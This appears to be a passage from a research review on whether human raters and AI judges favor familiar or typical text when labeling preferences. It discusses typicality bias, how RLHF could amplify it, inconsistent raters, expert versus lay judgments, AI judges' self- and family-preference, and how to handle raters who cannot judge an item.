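
### Research ideas from people and from AI

Reviews of research ideas are closer to preference labeling, because some of the ideas come from language models. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), researchers in natural language processing scored ideas written by AI and by other researchers in the field. Averaged by reviewer, the AI ideas scored 0.94 points higher for novelty and 0.73 points higher for excitement, with no reliable difference in feasibility. So the ideas that reviewers found more novel also excited them more, unlike the medical school's most novel proposals. But these reviewers judged novelty themselves, whereas Boudreau and colleagues calculated it from index terms.

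These averages don't show whether familiarity with a topic predicted a reviewer's scores. Reviewers could be harsher on every idea about a topic they know well without changing the gap between AI and human ideas. To find out, researchers would need to know how familiar each reviewer was with each idea's topic, and compare each reviewer's scores on familiar and unfamiliar topics. They could also check whether the gap changes with familiarity. If AI ideas lose their lead among the reviewers who know the topic best, those reviewers may be seeing flaws that others miss.

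## Do human preference labels for language models favor the familiar?

Labels on language model outputs are more direct evidence than grant reviews, because developers train on labels like these. Preference datasets rarely record what raters knew, so researchers looking for a preference for the familiar have mostly measured how common a text is by the probability a language model gives it.

### A preference for typical text

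A user who asks a trained language model for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think that raters are partly responsible. Because people tend to like and believe what they have met before or can process easily, they expect raters to favor conventional text, and models trained on the labels to produce more of it. They call this preference typicality bias and write the reward for a response as:

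reward = r_true + α · log(p_base) + ε

r_true is the response's true usefulness. p_base is the probability that a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text, gives the response after reading the prompt. ε depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when raters compare two answers to the same prompt. α is the strength of the typicality bias. With an α of 0.57, a response gets about 0.4 extra points for being twice as probable as an equally useful one.

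To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model. They fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which response in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates had a standard error of about 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result.

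In these pairs, a response one standard deviation more typical than the other had a predicted chance of about 59 percent of getting the higher rating. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and allowed for differences in correctness, the estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one. Across five base models, the share ranged from 51.6 to 61.7 percent. Only two of the datasets consist of human labels. The share was 51.6 to 56.4 percent in the one that contains summaries and 56.2 to 60.8 percent in HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labeled the third dataset, and the fourth is a hybrid. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest figure could be due to chance. The check also doesn't control for quality, so raters may have preferred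 some of the more probable responses because they were better.

### Common text and familiar text

The HelpSteer estimate holds correctness fixed, but two equally correct answers can differ in quality. For example, two answers about wound care may both be free of mistakes, but one may omit how often to change the dressing, or be so badly organized that a reader gets lost, and so deserve a lower helpfulness rating. If worse answers also tend to be less probable under the base model, α will be positive even if raters don't care how typical a text is.

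Badly written text probably has a lower probability on average. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier findings that text sampled to be improbable is often incoherent, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range. Some of the measured α could therefore reflect a reasonable dislike of incoherent answers.

Length could also contribute. The opening words of a text are the hardest to predict, so a short text tends to have a lower average probability per token than a long one. When Nik Khah and Bahreini scored very short stories, one consisting of the single word "Silence" was rated extremely surprising until they gave the scoring model the writing prompt first. Zhang and colleagues' equation includes the prompt, which should remove much of the problem, but their regression doesn't control for length. If raters find longer answers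 more helpful because they cover more, α could include some of that preference.

A base model gives a text the same probability whoever reads it, which is the larger difficulty for a study of knowledge asymmetry. A wound-care answer written in hospital-ward phrases has the same p_base for the nurse, who knows those phrases, as for the structural engineer, who doesn't. Common text is probably familiar to most people, so α may capture the part of familiarity that raters share, but it can't capture the part that differs between them. And because both responses in every HelpSteer pair answer the same prompt, α mostly reflects differences in wording and method, and provides little evidence about a rater who knows one subject better than another.

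Reward models also favor common words, which looks like further evidence of the same bias. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. More common words got reliably higher scores in eight of the models, in all ten when the question was about the "best" thing, and in seven when it was about the "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so they then controlled for how positive each word was. The effect remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst".

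They compare this to the mere exposure effect but suspect a different cause. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained to predict text, and some of that model's tendency toward common words may carry over into the scores. The reward model could then favor common words even if the raters didn't. So these results don't confirm that raters are biased, but they show another way a preference for typical text can enter training.

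### How training could amplify the preference

Let τ be the strength of RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original model, which here is the base model (λ in the earlier calculation with the nurse's labels). The best possible policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

p_base · e^(reward/τ)

Zhang and colleagues put their reward equation into this formula. The typicality term becomes e^(α · log(p_base)/τ), which equals p_base raised to the power α/τ. The formula already contains p_base once, so the two powers add up:

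p_trained ∝ p_base^γ · e^(r_true/τ), with γ = 1 + α/τ

Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and two equally useful responses keep their original odds. With any positive α, γ is greater than 1 and the more probable response becomes even more likely. A weaker penalty makes γ larger because the reward then has more influence on the model.

Suppose two answers are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. With α = 0.57 and τ = 0.5, γ is 2.14 and the first answer rises to about 70 percent. With τ = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the first answer rises to about 94 percent. The effect is just as strong with more answers. If five equally good jokes start at 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent, a γ of 6.7 raises the first to 73 percent and lowers the last to less than 0.1 percent.

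Typicality bias can also prevent training from improving the answers. Suppose the 40 percent answer is better by 0.23 points, about the same as the bonus the 60 percent answer gets for being more typical. The rewards are then about equal, and training leaves the split at about 60 to 40. If raters had no typicality bias, training with τ = 0.1 would raise the better answer's share to about 87 percent.

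These numbers are only an illustration, because the scale of α doesn't match the formula. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the equivalent α is 0.57 divided by 200. With τ = 0.1, γ is then only 1.03, and an answer with a 60 percent probability stays at about 60 percent. But long responses usually differ in total probability by much more than 60 to 40. If one is more probable by 0.1 log units per token, its typicality bonus at τ = 0.1 still multiplies its odds by about 1.8. Typicality bias could therefore matter for long answers, but these estimates can't show that it accounts for most of the lost variety.

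Other stages of training also make language models more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through training. Each version wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They then used each family's base model to measure how unpredictable the other family's stories were.

Zephyr's stories became 24.9 percent less surprising per token after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. After training on preference pairs, they were still 24.0 percent less surprising than before fine-tuning. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2 and 7.0 percent. By this measure, the whole drop in surprise happened before either model was trained on preference pairs.

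Nik Khah and Bahreini found a larger role for preference training with another measure, which compared how surprising each story was to a family's fully trained model and to its own base model. By that measure, the stories kept moving toward the trained model's typical writing during preference training. The models may have been developing a style of their own that was no more predictable to an outside model. The study covered only two small model families and ten prompts, so it can't settle how much raters contribute in general, but it shows that a model can become more predictable without raters.

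*Verbalized Sampling* is named after its remedy for repetitive outputs, in which the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. In creative writing, this made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. A trained model can therefore still produce less typical answers. But the remedy might work just as well if supervised fine-tuning had caused the repetition, so its success isn't evidence that raters prefer typical text.

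### Labels from people without an opinion

A nurse who can't judge a bridge text may still have to label it. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference datasets contain many such answers, especially to questions about values. They cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related.

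Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same instability in two datasets of human scores from 0 to 100. In one of them, PRISM, people scored language model responses. There were 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the person had scored exactly the same exchange more than once. One person scored the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54.

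Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They classified another 14 as preferences made up on the spot, because a reader could see the answer about Kanye West as either balanced or evasive. All 44 cases were already inconsistent, so these counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

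In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. One person gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximize power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the two requests as equivalent. A reactor engineer would presumably see that they are, while someone who knows nothing about boron could judge them only by tone. That may explain the scores, but it is a guess, because the researchers didn't test what anyone knew about reactors.

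The inconsistent raters differed systematically from the others as well as adding noise. People with below-average inconsistency scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the inconsistent raters, the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. This is a large effect, but it concerns harm ratings of single prompts, and nobody has shown a similar effect on pairwise choices. The consistent raters also weren't necessarily right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, which could explain some of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

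Pairwise choices can be unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Raters would have the same rate of agreement if they had an 80 percent chance of choosing one particular response in each pair and chose independently each time.

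Repeating a comparison can identify a rater who guesses, but not one who always picks the familiar text by default. If the nurse has no opinion about bridges and so picks the wound-care text every time, she will pass any test of consistency, and her non-attitude about the bridge text will look like a firm preference. Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms can show how often this happens, because neither analysis compared answers about subjects a rater knew with answers about subjects they didn't.

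Reward models may also hide how divided raters are. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39 percent of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs to find out why. In about 10 percent of the sampled pairs from each dataset, one reason was that the responses assumed different levels of knowledge in the reader, as with a simple and a technical explanation of Schrödinger's cat. Errors that raters missed or weighed differently played a part in 14 percent of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 24 percent from HelpSteer2. Differences in length were a more common reason than either.

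Standard reward models trained on these labels favored one response about as strongly in the disputed pairs as in the others. If nurses prefer one explanation and engineers the other, a reward model may therefore treat the slightly more popular one as clearly better. The reasons for disagreement in *Diverging Preferences* come from the researchers' own reading of the responses, so they are only a rough guide to what raters knew or failed to notice.

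### Experts and laypeople on the same outputs

In several recent studies, experts and laypeople judged the same texts. This tests more directly whether knowledge changes preference labels, though the experts know more about both texts, not just one.

The largest of these studies used literary writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of creative writing programs and three AI systems to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with the same training and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who wrote them. When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, trained readers mostly preferred the human passage, while general readers leaned toward the AI one. The reported odds ratios for writing quality imply that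 trained readers chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time and general readers about 57 percent.

Random error alone would not normally produce this difference. If general readers had the same taste as trained ones but judged less reliably, their β would be lower and their choices would fall between 27 and 50 percent. Instead, their choices were above 50 percent. They also agreed very little with one another, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A weak shared preference can therefore produce a clear majority even when individual labels look almost random.

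Clichés may explain part of the gap. Trained readers were less likely to choose a passage when detection software was more confident that an AI had written it, and the density of clichés accounted for 16 percent of that effect. General readers did not mark down such passages. Clichés are very familiar wording, so people who know a craft well may dislike familiar phrases that other readers accept. If so, α could be lower for experts than for laypeople, or even negative. But Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't estimate α, and their detection scores measure how much a text resembles AI writing, not how common its phrases are.

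After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, both groups preferred the AI passages, which complicates this explanation. Trained readers chose them for quality 58 percent of the time and general readers 70 percent. Trained readers therefore didn't object to AI writing as such once it lost its usual habits. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also found that the gap between experts and laypeople narrowed, from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points, but its design is so close to this study's that it adds little independent support.

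*The Reader is the Metric* (2025), an analysis of five public datasets, also found that readers differ in which features of creative writing they value. One group, mostly laypeople, valued readability and rich language. Processing fluency could explain this, but these readers may also just enjoy accessible stories. In fiction, preferring a text that reads easily isn't necessarily an error.

In health and counseling, it is easier to identify what a rater has missed. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that a language model wrote to distressed people on Reddit, some as a friend and some as a therapist. Both kinds were soothing, but in the larger set of replies, the friend agreed more often with the poster's view of events and of the other people involved, which might reinforce a mistaken interpretation. Two raters with clinical training and 94 laypeople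 looked for this kind of agreement. Of the 30 cases where both clinical raters found it, the majority of laypeople noticed it in 18.

Laypeople rated the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4, so they neither clearly preferred nor marked down the replies that agreed more with the writer. They resemble the grant reviewers who may have overlooked flaws in proposals from distant fields. The two clinical raters agreed only moderately about when a reply endorsed the writer's view, which weakens the comparison. Chi and colleagues also don't report how helpful the clinical raters found the replies, so the study shows a difference in what people noticed but not in what they preferred.

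Lay ratings may not follow expert ones even on a simple task such as judging summaries. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers' ratings did not track experts' ratings on coherence, consistency, relevance or fluency. For consistency, the agreement was −0.35, worse than chance. The crowdworkers also failed to separate the four criteria, so they may have rated each summary on one general impression. They may have lacked expertise or worked hurriedly, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

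The evidence on medical answers is mixed. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than specialists' answers, while professionals preferred the specialists'. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from chatbots. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand, which suggests that people who choose the easier text can end up choosing the worse one. With Gemini, laypeople put more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate, which suggests that lay judgments can follow accuracy. Both results come from very few raters.

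Experts and laypeople sometimes agree about which answer is better. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about medication. Evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level preferred the physicians' answers in 98.6, 97.1 and 100 percent of cases. They differed more about mistakes, reporting wrong information in 46, 33 and 56 percent of ChatGPT's answers respectively. When one answer is much better, people may be able to choose it without finding every error in the other. Differences in knowledge probably matter more when the two answers are close in quality.

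More expertise doesn't always mean a preference for human work. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists rated answers from language models and licensed therapists, and the models' answers scored higher on every measure. People with more than ten years of experience in therapy rated one model, Llama, higher than other raters did. In *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires* (2025), 13 experts clearly preferred survey statements that a language model had written from scratch to versions it had only pretested, while 238 survey participants were about evenly split. This fits the noise model, which predicts that laypeople's choices will be closer to 50-50 than experts'.

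These studies show that people who know more about a field often give different labels from laypeople. They don't show that laypeople consistently prefer the more familiar text. Most of the studies didn't measure how familiar each text was to each labeler, and experts may want different things from a text as well as knowing more about its subject.

### Has anyone measured what raters know about each item?

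MultiPref, one of the datasets in *Diverging Preferences*, comes closer than most because it has both expert and crowdworker labels for the same pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref contains 10,461 response pairs, each with two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Raters also judged which response was more truthful and how strongly they preferred it. *ResponseRank* used one of the four labels at random for training and a majority vote for testing, which mixes the two groups. Separating the groups would let a researcher estimate α for each and check whether crowdworkers favor typical text more than experts do.

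But even a clear difference between the groups wouldn't reveal knowledge asymmetry, because a graduate degree shows that a rater knows the prompt's field, not whether they know the method in one response better than the method in the other. Two nurses with the same degree may have learned to calculate doses in different ways, and MultiPref would count both as experts on both answers.

The studies of preference labels described here measured how common a text is, how consistent a rater is, or how much a rater knows about a whole field, but none measured how well a rater knew each of the two items in a comparison. The case that raters favor the item they know better therefore depends on combining these results with the more controlled experiments on quizzes, bets and grant proposals.

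A study could measure it with the two methods of calculating a dose. Researchers would first give each nurse a short test on each method and ask which one she uses at work. The nurses would then compare pairs of answers, one by each method, some with planted mistakes. If nurses prefer correct answers by the method they know better, but also reject wrong answers by that method more often, their labels show shrinkage. If they prefer the method they use at work whether or not the answer is correct, even when they scored equally well on both tests, their labels show a familiarity offset. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, they would know which answer was better without relying on anyone's taste.

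## Do AI judges favor text that is familiar to them?

Developers now get many comparison labels from language models instead of people. The model, called a judge, is shown two responses to a prompt and asked which is better. Human preference datasets don't record how familiar each text is to the rater, but developers can measure this for a judge using the probability it assigns to the text. Studies of typicality bias in human labels had torely on one base model's probabilities for all raters. Studies of AI judges are therefore direct evidence about AI labels, though only indirect evidence about human ones.

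### Measuring familiarity

To measure how familiar a text is to a judge, researchers feed it to the model one token at a time and record the probability the model gave to each token that came next. They then average the logarithms of these probabilities. An average of 0 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and lower numbers mean that the text was harder to predict. Perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale:

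perplexity = e^(−average log-probability per token)

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means being as uncertain as if choosing among k equally likely options. If a judge gives each token of a wound-care answer a probability of one half, the average log-probability is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2. If it gives each token a probability of one quarter, the average is −1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

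Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a judge, not how much the judge knows about the subject. A text with low perplexity can still be wrong, because a common mistake about bridges, for example, can be very easy to predict.

### Do judges prefer text they find probable?

The claim that AI judges favor familiar text comes from Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wanted to explain why some judges favor their own output. In their data, people had chosen between a response from GPT-4 and one from another model. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

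Wataoka and colleagues tested their explanation on six open models because GPT-4's perplexities weren't available. They grouped pairs of responses by the difference in perplexity, then compared the judges' choices with people's choices in each group. Four of the six judges favored the lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did, and so did several newer Llama models. For those four, it made little difference whether one of the responses was their own. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favor their own output because it is familiar to them.

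This comparison uses people's choices as the measure of quality, so it understates the judges' bias if people also favor typical text, and may overstate the bias if people missed errors that the judges caught. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that text with high perplexity may come from subjects that a judge understands poorly. In that case, shrinkage could explain part of the result, and judges should also rate bad text more harshly when it is familiar. Wataoka and colleagues did not test this.

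Later work makes it harder to explain self-preference by familiarity alone. If that explanation were right, all judges should favor their own output, because every judge that Wataoka and colleagues measured assigned its own output a higher probability, on average, than other models' output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of responses of about equal quality. Eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently chose its own response in 19 percent of pairs, but it consistently chose similar responses in 42 percent of pairs that didn't include its own. Two other AI models decided which responses were equal in quality, so their preferences could have affected these results.

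Some apparent self-preference comes from a lack of expertise, because a judge that can't solve a problem often can't recognize the right solution either, whoever wrote the wrong one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), when Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly and another model correctly on a set of math problems, it still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and found that uncertainty about the question accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. But two models can make the same mistake, so the replacement may still have matched what the judge would have answered.

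### Judges from the same family

Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a judge may also find text from its developer's other models familiar. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge evaluated its own responses.

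A model family's responses can do well with its own judge simply because they are good, so Awuni and colleagues compared how the same family's responses did with different judges. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (6.7 on average). Adjusting for human judgments of quality did not reduce the effect.

The judges gave responses from their own family a mean log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for the others (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the coefficient for being from the same family fell 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even comparison, a response from the judge's own family would have a 57 percent chance of winning under the first coefficient and 53 percent under the second.

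This result is consistent with judges favoring familiar text, but it doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. Similar training could lead models in the same family both to write in a certain style and to rate that style highly. The judges would then find the text easy to predict but choose it for its style. Text that the judges find probable may also be better in ways that the human labels didn't capture. In this kind of regression, adding a strong predictor can change the other coefficients for mathematical reasons alone, so 61 percent is not the share of the favoritism that familiarity causes. The probabilities also covered only the first 400 characters of each response.

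A better test would vary how predictable a text is without changing its quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create such pairs of stories with one small model. Asking the model for an improbable story did not make its stories less predictable. Making its word choices more random did, but when they read four of the resulting stories closely, one contradicted itself. Selecting the less predictable of the model's ordinary stories caused similar problems. When the two researchers rated the stories without knowing which was which, they preferred the more predictable one in six of eight pairs. They did not run the test on judges, because a judge with the same preference might have been correctly choosing the better story.

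The study was more successful in testing whether training makes judges prefer predictable writing. It followed two model families through training and had each version choose the better of two stories. In the main estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point, but the data could not rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so the study can't show whether judges reward predictability itself.

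### English against other languages

An AI judge that compares an English answer with a Yoruba one is the closest AI counterpart to a rater who knows one item's language better than the other's. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions, one right and one wrong. One answer was in English and the other in one of 14 other languages, and they prompted the judges to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which means they favored English answers. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favored English and others favored the language of the question.

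Shrinkage alone would not produce this preference for English. Suppose a right answer has quality 1, a wrong one has quality −1 and the judge's prior estimate is 0, with a ρ of 0.9 for English and 0.3 for Yoruba. The judge's estimates for the English and Yoruba answers are then 0.9 and −0.3 if the English answer is right, and −0.9 and 0.3 if the Yoruba answer is right. The gap is 1.2 in both cases, so the judge picks the right answer 77 percent of the time in either language. If English answers also get an offset of 0.4, the judge is right 83 percent of the time when the right answer is in English and 69 percent when it is in Yoruba. The preference looks more like an offset, although a judge with a lower prior estimate for Yoruba answers would behave the same way.

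Zhou and colleagues then asked whether low perplexity alone explained the preference. The correlation between the difference in perplexity and the judge's preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity explained roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, one judge favored an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English answer. Knowing the language of the answers improved predictions of the judge's preference most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese.

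Language therefore seems to matter beyond perplexity, but these results may exaggerate how much. To measure perplexity fairly, Zhou and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers in each judge's usual style, and they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. Rewriting errors would make perplexity look less important than it is.

### A taste that models share

If AI judges favor familiar text, and the text most familiar to them is their own, each judge should have different favorites. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found little sign of this when he reanalyzed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models each wrote descriptions of products, papers and films, and all five chose between those descriptions and ones written by people. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent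 of the time.

Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data make an advantage of more than about 4 points unlikely. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin also has a commercial interest in the question, because he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

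This does not rule out a preference for familiar text, because model-written text may be familiar to all models. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that rewriting by three recent AI systems lowered the perplexity of personal stories under GPT-2, a much older model, by 4.5 to 22.6 percent. Nik Khah and Bahreini also found that trained models from two families largely agreed on which stories were familiar, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.80. Shared preferences could therefore come from shared familiarity, but Żatuchin did not measure perplexity, and models may also prefer qualities unrelated to it.

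Laurito and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict the same-family effect. They compared model-written text with human writing, whereas Awuni and colleagues compared models' responses with each other. A preference for model-written text would favor both responses in Awuni's comparisons but only one of the two texts in Laurito's. Laurito's experiment also included only one pair of models from the same company, too few to measure a family effect.

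Reward models show traces of similar preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models scored text differently when it was unusually typical of a particular language model. The correlations between typicality and score averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Some were positive and others negative, so a reward model can penalize a language model's style as well as favor it.

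### Replacing people or mixing judges

An AI judge has probably been trained on plenty of text about both wound care and bridges, so its knowledge of the two may be more even than the nurse's. But it can have other gaps, such as a language it reads poorly or a problem it can't solve. If one judge labels a whole dataset, those gaps affect every label, whereas a group of nurses and engineers would partly make up for one another's. Replacing people with an AI judge changes which texts are familiar to the rater, but it may not make the comparison fairer.

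Mixing judges from different model families can reduce favoritism toward any one family. Suppose a panel has one judge from each of four families, and each judge favors its own family by 6.7 points. If two of these families compete, their judges' preferences cancel, but if one competes against a family with no judge on the panel, it keeps an average advantage of about 1.7 points. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family for judging, but warns that models' training data overlap, so some bias may remain.

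A panel of AI judges can't cancel out a preference that all its members share, such as one for GPT-4's product descriptions. Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a judge less weight when it assigns a text a very high probability, but this does little if every other judge assigns the text an equally high probability.

Judges from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models' errors.

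*SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data, found that judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Adding a judge from a new family therefore helps more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. Both studies show that judges share errors, but neither measured familiarity, so they don't show whether judges share errors because they are familiar with the same texts.

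Developers can check AI judges for a bias toward familiar text more easily than they can check people. If they record the probability each judge gives to both responses, as Awuni and colleagues recommend, they can see whether it tends to choose the more probable, and so more familiar, one. Human-written responses of known quality would make the check more informative, because a judge that keeps choosing worse but more probable text can't be choosing on merit.

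## What should a rater do who cannot judge one of the items?

If a form offers only "A is better" and "B is better", the nurse has to label a pair even when she can't judge the bridge text. Whether letting her abstain solves this depends on what her abstention means, what the developer does with it and who is left to label the pair.

### Four reasons not to choose

A rater may have no preference between two texts because they are equally good, which is a tie, or because both are too bad to choose. She may also find them incomparable, for instance if one is accurate but hard to follow and the other is clear but incomplete. Or she may not know enough about one of them to judge it.

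These answers should affect training differently. A tie is evidence that two texts deserve about the same score. If both are bad, both scores should be low, but the Bradley-Terry formula can't express this because it uses only the difference between the scores. Incomparable texts may need separate scores for accuracy and clarity. A rater's lack of knowledge is not evidence about either text, so it shouldn't change either text's score, but recording it is still useful because it shows which pairs need a better-informed rater.

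In practice, forms merge these answers or leave some of them out. All Our Ideas, an open-source website where people vote on pairs of ideas, has a single "I can't decide" button. New York City used the site to ask residents for ideas to make the city greener, and 3,178 of the 31,893 responses (10 percent) were "I can't decide" (Salganik and Levy, 2012, *Wiki surveys*). A resident could have pressed the button because they liked both ideas, disliked both or didn't understand one of them.

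Salganik and Levy left these responses out of their statistical model. The site also discards the vote that follows each one, because someone in an earlier survey had kept pressing the button until their favorite idea came up. As a result, a resident who honestly admits that they can't judge one pair also loses their vote on the next.

Preference datasets have similar gaps. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected labels on more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Raters could choose either response, with three degrees of strength, or mark "Neither response is valid", but they had no option for a tie or for not knowing. Three to five people labeled each pair, and the researchers removed any pair that at least one of them marked as having no valid response. Pairs whose preferences averaged zero stayed in the published dataset but not in the data for training reward models.

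Other forms offer a tie. Raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the same", and those for *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) could choose "Tie" or "Both Fail". *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, also describes a "Tie" option, which counts as half a win for each model. None of these options fits a nurse who can judge only one of the two responses.

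In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) used a label that combined "both bad" with "cannot judge". Raters chose it for 8.3 percent of 1,500 pairs, but the data don't show how often they meant that they couldn't judge. The researchers counted these pairs, like ties, as half a win for each side. This probably made little difference, because the raters saw the correct answer to each question.

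Counting each rater who can't judge as half a vote for each text would make a large difference to the result. Suppose 20 raters know both texts and 16 of them choose A, while 80 others can't judge. If the developer leaves out the 80, A wins 80 percent of the votes, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a lead of 1.39 points. If the developer splits their votes, A's share falls to 56 percent and its lead to 0.24 points. The reward model would then learn that the texts are almost equally good, although the 80 raters didn't know whether they were.

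Asking raters how confident they are doesn't solve the problem either. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used a three-point confidence scale, but low confidence can mean that two responses are close in quality or that the rater doesn't understand one of them.

### Are abstentions really ties?

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether a developer can treat undecided people as if they had no preference. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient. Another 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide, and they did so 30 percent of the time.

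Among people who had to choose, the more popular patient in each question received 83.4 percent of the votes. Among those who could choose a coin flip instead, that patient received 88.7 percent if the researchers dropped the coin flips, and 77.3 percent if they counted each as half a vote for either patient. Both results differed reliably from the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who preferred a coin flip would have chosen the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time when forced, so they had a preference, though a weaker one than people who were willing to choose.

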